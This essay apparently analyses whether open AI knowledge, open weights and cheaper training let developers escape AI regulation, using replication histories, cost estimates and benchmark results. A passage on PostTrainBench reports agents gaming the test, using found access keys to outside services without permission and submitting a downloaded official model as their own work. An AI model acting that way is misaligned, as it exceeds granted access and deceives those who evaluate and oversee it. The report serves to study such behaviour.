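# Open access to AI knowledge and tools as a way around AI regulation

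## The argument and the terms it depends on

Much regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) places duties on developers, the organisations that build and release AI systems. A government may require a developer to test a system before release, report accidents, or wait for permission. These duties depend on officials knowing who the developers are, and a long-standing objection is that they often will not. Universities and companies teach AI methods in free courses, researchers publish them in papers, programmers release working code, and some companies let anyone download a finished system. If people can learn to build such a system, or simply copy one, rules that bind well-known companies may have little effect on people unknown to regulators.

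The objection's strength depends on what a person needs besides knowledge, which systems the rules cover, and what it means to "avoid" a rule.

### What building a model takes

A model is a program that produces text, images or other outputs using patterns learned from examples. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, software runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and the model's code can use the model without repeating the training.

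To produce its own weights, a developer needs methods, code, data, compute and skilled people. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Some laws attach duties only to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Skilled people bring what they have read and also tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing.

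The mix of resources changes from stage to stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, collecting and cleaning data can take a lot of labour. Pre-training, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which adapts the model to particular purposes, needs less compute but also takes a lot of labour. The experts estimate that the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars. Such systems are built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

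Someone who starts from an existing model can skip most of this. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which costs a small fraction of what training it from scratch would. One form of it, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can spread capabilities that someone else paid to develop.

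"Building AI" can therefore mean training a frontier model, training a small model for one narrow task, or fine-tuning someone else's weights. These activities differ in cost by many orders of magnitude, and what is true of one may not be true of the others.

### What developers make public

Developers can publish their methods, code, data and weights, but not their chips or staff. Sastry, Heim and colleagues base much of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on this difference. Data and algorithms are intangible, and their use is hard to control once they are public. A chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can deny others access by disconnecting it.

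*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses a scale of openness that starts with models kept on the developer's own servers, which outsiders can only send requests to. Models with public weights come next, followed by models with public weights, code and training data and no restrictions on use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Open-source AI is a narrower category that also requires the release of code and enough information about the data for others to study, change and rebuild the model. According to the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, anyone with the right setup can run an open-weight model, while an open-source release lets them build a similar model themselves.

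Common usage is looser, and companies often advertise a release as "open" when they have shared only the weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Some call a model open-source even though its licence limits commercial use. In the online forum that *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines, some users reserved the term for models that come with their training data and code, while others cared mainly about what they could do with whatever a company shared.

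Access to a model's weights matters more for avoiding regulation than how the model is labeled, because a person who has the weights needs no large training run. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones in quality by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

But public knowledge of methods is patchier than the objection suggests. Some developers describe their work in detail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as an evidence gap how little outsiders know about how companies develop most of the leading models. Trade secrecy is part of the reason. The specific choices behind this year's best model are mostly private, even though anyone can study the general principles of training a large one.

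### Scherer's four properties

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American attorney Matthew Scherer made an early and detailed case that AI is hard to regulate. Part of his case concerns *ex ante* regulation, which acts before harm occurs (through a licence or an inspection, for example), as opposed to *ex post* remedies such as a lawsuit for compensation. He compared AI with the typical industrial dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear plants, chemical works and car factories. These needed costly buildings and equipment, and workers on site. Few bodies other than governments and large corporations could afford them, and hardly anyone could run one in secret, so regulators could easily tell who was creating a risk and where. Scherer argued that AI research differs in four ways.

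AI development is *discreet*, meaning that it needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a fairly modern computer and an internet connection can contribute to an AI project from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Inspectors then have no plant to visit, and a licensing office may never learn that the project exists.

It is also *diffuse*, meaning that the people who work on one component may be far apart and belong to no common organisation. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 modifications. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes. Some gave their location as Switzerland, France, the United States or India, and others gave none. Regulators have no company to give orders to when a group works this way, and a country that restrains its own citizens may barely slow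 the project.

*Discrete*, as distinct from *discreet*, means that the parts of a system can come from different places and times without conscious coordination. Programmers who improve a free library often cannot know who will use it later, and a company may combine that library with off-the-shelf hardware and software from firms that have never heard of one another. A regulator who examines a component before anyone has used it has little to judge, since any danger may arise only from the combination.

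Finally, AI systems are *opaque*. A car has about 30,000 parts, but its designers, parts makers and ordinary mechanics all understand how they fit together. The code inside an AI system, by contrast, may be secret and hard to reconstruct from the finished product. A regulator who has found the developer and can examine the product may therefore still miss a dangerous defect.

The four problems are not equally important to an argument about public knowledge. Opacity in Scherer's sense comes largely from secrecy, and one of his remedies is a law requiring sellers to publish their code and specifications. More openness would reduce opacity but make discreet and diffuse development easier. Scherer also thought the law had already coped with products assembled from many firms' parts, since courts long ago worked out how to divide liability for a defective car. John Danaher, who reconstructed the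 case for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), ranked the problems differently, with diffuseness and opacity as the most serious. He thought diffuseness called for worldwide coordination, and the record on climate change and nuclear weapons gave him little hope of achieving it.

Scherer did not conclude that regulation was hopeless. Although people can develop AI in a garage, the important work will not necessarily happen there. Large companies were already investing heavily (Google had paid $500 million for the laboratory DeepMind in 2014), and they had the advantages of scale, money and staff. He added that these advantages would matter even more if computing power turned out to be crucial, because governments, big research institutions and large corporations owned most of the world's fastest computers.

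Computing power has proved crucial at the frontier, so Scherer's reply on this point has held up better than his example of the garage. But his examples of sharing are pieces of code. Downloadable weights differ from code because they contain the result of someone else's expensive training run. A person in a dorm room still cannot train a frontier model, but may be able to run or adapt one that was recently at the frontier.

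### The modern argument

Recent versions of the argument take this into account. In a short July 2023 note, *Preventing AI proliferation seems hard*, Matuschak doubted that a few organisations could keep exclusive control of advanced AI. He expected better methods to keep lowering the barriers to "indie models", and he asked what would happen with all the former employees of the big laboratories. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance.

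In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons could work, at great cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, that its core techniques are well known, and that adversaries can match the most advanced systems within months.

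In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson starts from his estimate that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. A regulator who wants to keep control of systems of a given power has to watch more and more organisations as they become able to make, buy or rent one.

These writers want different things. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend investment in society's defences, while Hanson warns that a regulator's powers could grow to cover most software. With the pieces put together, the argument against rules on developers runs as follows:

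1. The knowledge needed to build AI systems is public.
2. The other inputs are within reach of many people, or soon will be.
3. Regulators cannot see small developers.
4. What small developers build or run matters for the risks at issue.

Therefore, people can avoid rules on developers.

The argument depends on several facts that may change within a year: whether the knowledge is public, what the other inputs cost and whom regulators can see. Whether small developers matter is also an empirical question, but only once someone has decided which risks the rules are for. If the worry is fake intimate images, a modest model on a home computer is enough to cause harm, but if it is that the most capable systems might escape human control, a model two years behind the frontier may matter very little. Hanson allows for regulation that covers only the most powerful systems of the day and loosens the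 rules for older levels of capability, although he thinks its scope would still widen quickly if the rules held the leaders back.

The argument works only if all four premises are true of the same people, but the evidence for them often concerns different ones. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nation-states above all can catch up within months, and a state with a national AI programme is hardly a small, invisible developer. The student who follows a free course is nearly invisible but, working from scratch, will produce nothing close to the frontier. Hanson's figure concerns the price of answers, which bears on who can *use* a powerful model and only indirectly on who can train one. Open weights do most to fix this problem, since they give a large developer's product to people who could never have built it. The argument is therefore much stronger about running and adapting models than about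 creating them.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a rule can still be useful even if some people can avoid it. Kapoor and Narayanan are sceptical, but they accept that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities if governments did them well.

### Three meanings of circumvention

People who say that AI rules are easy to get around may mean any of three things, and each needs a different answer.

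One way around a rule is to escape detection. A developer who is subject to the rule breaks it, unlawfully, and nobody finds out. This is the problem that discreet and diffuse projects, as Scherer describes them, pose for regulators. Regulators could respond by improving monitoring or by aiming the rule at something easier to see.

Another way around a rule is to fall outside its legal scope, which involves no secrecy. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines the European Union's AI Act for openings of this kind. It uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, runs against its purpose, and is profitable. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that did not legally count as genetically modified. Under the AI Act, a firm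 might claim an exemption by presenting commercial work as scientific research, or by releasing a model under an open licence while sharing little of value. Firms have a financial incentive to do this. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some systems into compliance could cost up to €400,000. Fines for breaking the law can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Yew and colleagues concede that the Act was too new for much avoision to have been documented, so their examples are largely predictions based on other fields.

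The firms in these examples are mostly visible and well advised, unlike the hidden developer in the four-premise argument. Legislators can respond by redrafting the rule, and more surveillance would not help. Some developers may even be wrong about their legal position. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) raises the possibility that publishers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, rely on the open-source exception without meeting its conditions, which require more than posting a model on the site.

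In the remaining sense, getting around regulation means working from another jurisdiction. Scherer expected that firms could move AI development offshore if rules at home became too intrusive, since the work needed little equipment. That is less true of frontier training, which needs huge numbers of chips, than of the projects he described. A law can also apply to developers abroad. The AI Act covers foreign providers whose systems' output is intended for use in the Union, partly to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". This gives officials leverage over companies that want European customers, but much less over a foreign group that posts free weights and has no staff or assets in Europe. Regulating such a group requires agreements between governments.

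### Five things a regulator can aim at

The word "developers" in the argument's conclusion obscures the choice of where to regulate. A government can intervene at several points in AI development and its effects, and public knowledge weakens some of these interventions more than others.

- **Knowledge:** a government can restrict what researchers publish, teach or share about how to build AI systems.
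- **Weights:** it can set conditions on the release or export of trained models, and has to do so early, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.
- **Compute:** it can control or monitor the chips and data centres that large training runs depend on.
- **People:** it can limit who may study, build or have access to advanced AI, as the United States did in June 2026 when, according to Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models.
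- **Use:** it can forbid or penalise particular things that people do with AI, whoever built the model and wherever they obtained it.

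## Learning to build AI outside institutions

The argument against rules on developers starts from the premise that the knowledge needed to build AI is public. One way to test that premise is to look at what people have built without a job at an AI company. Since 2019, students and hobbyists have reproduced several well-known language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of them wrote down what they did, what they spent and where they got stuck, so their accounts show how far public knowledge took them and what else they needed.

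### Courses and teaching code

Anyone who starts now has far better material than those students had. The group fast.ai, which Jeremy Howard co-founded, offers a free course, *Practical Deep Learning for Coders*. Students must be able to program, but they don't need university mathematics, and they train working models from the first lessons. Stanford University's *Language Modeling from Scratch* is much harder. Its students write the main parts of a language model, including the tokenizer (which splits text into the units that the network processes) and the code that filters web pages to make training data. Stanford puts the lectures and assignments online, so outsiders can do the same exercises, although they have to find their own chips and nobody marks their work.

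Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, publishes long guides to training models on many chips at once, with notes on what went wrong in its own training runs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases a series of models called OLMo with their training data, their code and copies of the models saved at intervals during training. This makes OLMo open-source in the strict sense. A learner can compare each step of the training with its result, which someone with only the weights cannot do.

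Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, writes small programs for people who want to see how a language model works. His nanoGPT has about 300 lines of code for the model and another 300 for training it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in about four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips, according to benzales's notes in *nanoGPT*. Its successor, nanochat, came out in October 2025 and includes every step of building a simple chatbot, from raw text to a web page where the user can talk to the result. The program had around 8,000 lines at launch, according to Willison's *nanochat*. Someone can rent eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for about $24 an hour in total and, after four hours and roughly $100, have a model that can hold a basic conversation.

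Downloads of this material are easier to count than the people who learn from it. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that nanoGPT trains on, had close to 500,000 downloads a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). That is a lot for a dataset, but scripts can download the same file many times, and a download doesn't mean that anyone trained a model.

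### The students who copied GPT-2

OpenWebText exists because OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, for most of 2019. When OpenAI announced the model in February, it released only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and false news. OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce its work but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first, as it explained in a passage preserved in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

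Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In June 2019 he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, published under the name ConnorJL, that he had trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2. He estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on it, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 on building the dataset and running tests.

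The training itself would have cost far more, but Google paid for it. Its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme lent researchers TPUs, chips that Google designs for machine learning. Whenever Leahy ran short of compute, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. For the final run, he had about a week on a machine he described as more powerful than OpenAI's.

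In the notes to his code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Leahy wrote that his copy performed worse than the original and that he could find no bug to explain why. A LessWrong reader pointed out that it was weaker than even the small version that anyone could already download. Leahy had planned to publish his weights on 1 July, but decided against it after talking to staff at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His reason was that AI researchers needed shared safety norms before one of them built something truly dangerous.

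Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did much better that August, though neither had worked on language models before. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they rebuilt it by collecting the pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They wrote to OpenAI's researchers several times to clarify details, without success. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of training at about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google again supplied the compute. On most of the datasets they tried, their model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was similar to that of OpenAI's model.

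Much of the difference between the two attempts probably came from the code. Leahy wrote his own from OpenAI's description, which left out several training settings. The Brown students adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model, and kept nearly all of its settings.

Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that if two beginners could do this, an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could too. This goes further than their own case supports. The two were new to language modelling, but they were graduate students at a research university, with two of its computer science faculty as co-authors and a company willing to donate $50,000 of compute. Many people could have followed their method, but far fewer could also have paid for it.

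A later attempt to reproduce the smallest GPT-2 shows the same limit. *Part 1* describes how a lone programmer, bkkaggle, trained a copy in 2020 on 128 TPU cores from the same Google programme. The copy reached a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, worse than the 17 of OpenAI's model, after about an eighth as many training steps. By then the copies mattered less because OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, as scheduled.

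### EleutherAI's volunteers

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 but did not publish its 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had. In July of that year, Leahy and a few others set up a group on the chat service Discord, which they named EleutherAI, to make a public equivalent. The early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and few belonged to the academic machine-learning community (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022, *EleutherAI*).

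The group published models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights in March 2021, the 6-billion-weight GPT-J-6B a few months later and a model of 20 billion in February 2022. Each was the largest English-language model of its type that the public could download at the time. GPT-J-6B performed about as well on standard tasks as the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, according to EleutherAI (2021), but it was a small fraction of the size that the volunteers had set out to reach.

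By mid-2021 the group had code that it believed could train a model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, but a worldwide shortage of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, kept it from doing so. The largest model it completed in this series was about a ninth of that size.

Donors supplied the volunteers' compute. At first they used the TPUs that Google was still lending Leahy. In January 2021 the volunteers announced an agreement with the cloud company CoreWeave, which would supply free processors if EleutherAI thanked it publicly and released the weights. Even with this help, building the model with 20 billion weights was, according to EleutherAI, a "year-long odyssey" of shipping delays, technical problems and debugging.

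EleutherAI's experience is better evidence about how outsiders gain skills than about how they get chips. Phang and colleagues report that some people with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors, or led projects, within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from the group's own leaders. Members held nearly all their technical discussions in writing, on channels that anyone could join and search, so newcomers could learn by reading months of them and then asking questions. The discussions covered details of code, half-tested guesses and failed experiments, much of which never appears in papers. The main weakness was that unpaid volunteers lost interest, delivered late or left.

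EleutherAI closely fits Scherer's description of diffuse development. It had no premises or formal membership, and many contributors lived in different countries and used pseudonyms. But it was easy to find, because an official could have joined its server and read the plans for the next model, or called the few companies that were giving it compute. A group that wanted to hide would have had to give up open recruitment and donated compute, and EleutherAI could hardly have worked without either.

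### The price of a GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

Unlike the students of 2019, someone who wants a model like GPT-2 today does not need a sponsor. Karpathy has calculated how the cost has changed, and Willison (2026) reproduces his figures. Karpathy counts a training run as successful when the new model beats GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

In 2019 OpenAI used 32 TPUs for 168 hours, at a price of $8 an hour for each one:

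32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

In January 2026 nanochat passed GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours on a machine with eight H100s, which costs about $24 an hour to rent:

3.04 × $24 ≈ $73

The first figure is about 590 times the second, a ratio Karpathy rounds to 600. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 per year on average over seven years. *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) describes an earlier reproduction by Karpathy, which cost an amount between the two figures.

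| Year | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | $256 | about $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 H100 chips | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 | about $24 | about $73 |

Karpathy used the same kind of machine in 2024 and 2026, and its rental price fell only slightly. So nearly all of the saving between the two runs came from better methods and data, unless the later test of success was much easier to pass. The cost kept falling after January. The record on nanochat's public leaderboard was 2.76 hours by early February, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, lists a time of 1.65 hours in March, which would cost about $40 at $24 an hour.

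These figures cover only the final run, not the failed experiments that led to it, the data preparation, or the time of Karpathy and the other contributors, which would be expensive at market rates. A beginner who uses their code benefits from that work for free, but a developer who wants to do something the code was not written for has to repeat some of it.

A model like GPT-2, which was impressive in 2019, is now very far from the frontier. nanochat's documentation on Mintlify compares the model to a "kindergartener" in ability and puts its training compute at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 250,000 times as much. At nanochat's price per FLOP, a run of that size would cost about $18 million. The real cost would be higher because it is harder to keep thousands of chips working together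 than eight. Today's frontier runs use even more compute.

Howard, who has spent years teaching outsiders to train models, doesn't claim that a course is enough at this level. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), his essay against licensing developers, estimated that an organisation could train its own powerful model for around $100 million. He thought such models would spread easily, since any of the world's 2,000 largest companies and most governments could afford that. But those are the developers a regulator is most likely to know about.

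### Tacit knowledge

A group that has the money may still lack skills that nobody has written down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a well-known argument of this kind about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with designers, who described judgement that they had learned from colleagues over years and could not fully express in equations or diagrams.

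History seemed to support the designers. Spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb, and British scientists had helped to build it at the Los Alamos laboratory. Even so, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949 or Britain until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, much of the skill would disappear. A country that later wanted the bomb would then have to partly reinvent it, and could not simply copy it from documents. (Tacit knowledge was not the only cause of delay. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.)

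The argument applies only partly to machine learning. Someone with a bomb design still has to machine the parts and handle the materials, but a training program does the training itself when someone runs it on suitable hardware. Choosing nanochat's settings took judgement, and anyone who runs the script benefits from that judgement, even if they could not have made the same choices. The Brown students did something similar when they reused Grover's settings. Practice is also much easier in machine learning. A learner can train a small model, look at the result and try again the same afternoon, whereas a weapons designer may never see a full test.

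Still, published code runs unchanged only under conditions close to those its writers had in mind. Leahy tested his program thoroughly on one TPU, but it crashed when he tried it on two. Google's documentation described a way of linking several TPUs. After hours of searching, he read the underlying code and found that nobody had written that feature. He met more faults when he moved from single TPUs to a large linked group, and he could offer readers little advice on these beyond trial and error. His worst problem was that training finished without an error message and produced a model that was not very good. An experienced engineer might have recognised the cause, but Leahy could not look it up in a manual.

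Several of these faults appeared only when Leahy moved to more chips. If that is typical, tacit knowledge matters most in very large training runs, which are also the hardest to practise. A hobbyist can make a hundred mistakes with a model that costs $73 to train, but only a few companies can afford mistakes with one that costs $100 million, and it is their employees who learn from them. This is some reason to take seriously Matuschak's question about what happens when those employees leave.

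Tacit knowledge of machine learning may nonetheless spread more easily than the weapons designers' skill did. EleutherAI's members passed on a good deal of theirs through searchable chat, to people they had never met. Newcomers learned as apprentices do, by watching others work and asking questions, but they didn't need a university or an employer to do so.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

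The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most cited counterexample to the idea that only a few rich laboratories can build leading models. When its R1 model appeared in January 2025, many commentators credited young and inexperienced researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution checked this claim against the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications that also lists where authors worked.

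Of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, most of them for just one year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliated institutes accounted for 53 researchers, more than any other institution. The group was not especially inexperienced. The median researcher had 249 citations, and the median among the 31 people who had worked on all five papers was 501, compared with 338 for the researchers who wrote a comparable OpenAI document.

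An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, which brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same proportion as before.

Zegart and Johnston draw a lesson about national competition, that China can train AI researchers without American help. Their data are also evidence against the commentators' story about self-teaching. DeepSeek's researchers did not need American institutions, but nearly all of those Zegart and Johnston could trace had come through universities or research institutes. The team was also large, unlike the small developers whom regulators cannot see. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model listed 197 authors, 148 of them in research and engineering.

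The method is biased because a catalogue of academic publications will mostly find academics. In the update, 85 authors had no known affiliation, and anyone who had learned outside a university would probably be among them. Matching people by name is also risky with names as common as "B. Zhang", and some of the links to hospitals and medical schools may belong to other people. Such errors could change the exact shares, but they are unlikely to hide a large group of hobbyists among the 271.

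### AI agents in place of learned skill

People may soon be able to hand some of this work to AI agents, which are models that can write code, run it and act on the results over many steps. If agents can do what a trained engineer does, their users won't need an engineer's training. *PostTrainBench* measures how well agents can do one stage of development, post-training.

Each run starts with a small base model of 1 to 4 billion weights, which has only been pre-trained and is not yet much use as an assistant. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent gets one H100 chip and ten hours, with no starter code or human help. It has to find data, choose a training method and raise the model's score on a given test, such as competition mathematics or medical questions. The final result is an average over four base models and seven tests.

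*PostTrainBench* (2026) found that the best agent averaged 23.2% in March 2026, while the post-trained versions released by the base models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Agents beat these versions on some narrow tasks. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, higher than the official version.

Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, which scored 4.52% before post-training and 44.81% in its official post-trained version. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.48%, closing about four-fifths of that gap. These scores cover a single base model, so they can't be compared directly with the 23.2% from March.

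The average also hides large differences between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's agent beat the official version on function calling, by 93.5% to 84%, but scored 13.57% on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, where the official version scored 49.20%. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because an agent trains its model for one test at a time, whereas the official version is a single model that has to do reasonably well on all seven.

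The agents also cheated. Some trained on the test questions. Others found access keys to outside services and used them without permission to generate data, or downloaded the official post-trained version and submitted it as their own work. The researchers who built the benchmark knew to look for this. A beginner who relied on an agent might see a high score and be unable to tell whether the model had learned anything useful, so checking the work still takes some expertise.

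Researchers are trying to make the agents more capable in two ways. One is to organise the agents' work better, for instance by recording which datasets have helped. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several such projects. RSI-Dojo takes the other approach and trains models on many post-training tasks, so that the skill ends up in the weights. If this works and developers release the weights, people could download a model with the practical judgement of a post-training engineer.

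Whether agents would help outsiders catch up is less clear. Howard predicted in 2023 that people with full access to the best models would use them to build better ones and pull further ahead. The results in *TrainExplorer* only partly support this. The best agent used a proprietary model, but one running the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 30.30%, almost matching the 30.77% scored with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Outsiders can already download an agent that is nearly as good as some of the leading commercial ones at post-training, at least for small models.

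Each of these agents started with pre-trained weights that a company had already paid to produce. Ten hours on one H100 would not have been enough to produce them. Someone who only wants a capable small model does not need an agent, because the official version of Qwen3-4B is free to download and has a higher average score than any of the agents' versions.

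## How falling training costs widen access

The cost of training partly determines how long outsiders will depend on companies for pre-trained models. The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so a training run that only a few laboratories can afford today may fit a university's budget in a few years and a hobbyist's later. The second premise of the argument against rules on developers is that many people can obtain the other inputs or soon will be able to. Whether this is true depends largely on how fast training costs fall.

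### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys compute, at a rate that depends on hardware prices. Compute then produces a model, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good that model is. In symbols:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Developers spend money on computation and use it to train AI models. Over time, a dollar buys more computation, and the same amount of computation produces better performance. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

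The improvement lowers the compute and money needed to reach a given capability, so more people can afford it. It also means that the same budget buys a better model. For example, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

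If a large laboratory, a medium-sized company and a lone researcher each have a fixed budget, the laboratory will be the first to train a model with some new capability as efficiency improves. Further improvement lets the company do the same, and eventually the researcher can too. By then, the laboratory has used the same improvements to build a better model, so large investors still reach each new capability first, even as earlier ones spread.

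This simple picture probably understates the leaders' advantage, since their budgets have grown. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Better methods also reach some developers later than others. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies.

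A leading laboratory's advantage can also shrink if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a laboratory gains almost nothing by using more compute, and everyone else can catch up. But in a contest such as financial trading, whoever has even a slightly better model may win most of the rewards.

A regulator therefore needs to know whether a danger depends on having more capable AI than everyone else or on reaching a fixed level of capability. If it depends on a fixed level, the access effect will eventually bring that level within reach of small developers, however far ahead the leaders are. In a few fields, small developers may already be able to reach it. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.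 They warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

### How long a small developer has to wait

Suppose that a capability first takes C₀ FLOP to train, and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years the capability takes C₀/gᵗ FLOP. A developer who can afford B FLOP reaches it when C₀/gᵗ = B. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(g)

A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although OpenAI has not published the figure. Let the small developer's budget be 10²² FLOP, which would cost roughly $18,000 at nanochat's price per FLOP. C₀/B is then 2,000, and its natural logarithm is 7.60. The wait depends on g:

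- If g = 3, t = 7.60 / 1.10 ≈ 6.9 years.
- If g = 6, t = 7.60 / 1.79 ≈ 4.2 years.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the developer would match it in early 2030 at g = 3 and in mid-2027 at g = 6. A budget ten times as large would bring those dates forward by 2.1 years and 1.3 years.

Cheaper hardware shortens the wait further. Between 2006 and 2021 the number of FLOP that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years, which is a factor h of about 1.41 a year. A developer with a fixed budget in dollars can then afford B × hᵗ FLOP after t years, and the formula becomes:

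t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(g × h)

The wait falls from 6.9 to 5.3 years at g = 3, and from 4.2 to 3.6 years at g = 6, which would let the developer catch up with GPT-4 in autumn 2026. However, hardware may not have kept improving at the same rate since 2021, and people who rent chips pay more when demand is high.

The formula is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that the developer learns each new method as soon as it exists, has enough good data and makes no expensive mistakes. It also uses the same g for everyone, whether they train on one chip or 100,000.

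### Estimates of g

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. The researchers collected the scores of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They then fitted a known formula that relates a model's error to its size and its amount of training data, letting each unit of size and data count for more every year. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed for a given score halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This makes g about 2.8, which most writers round to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training.

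Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider measure of ability. They combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same test. On this scale a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

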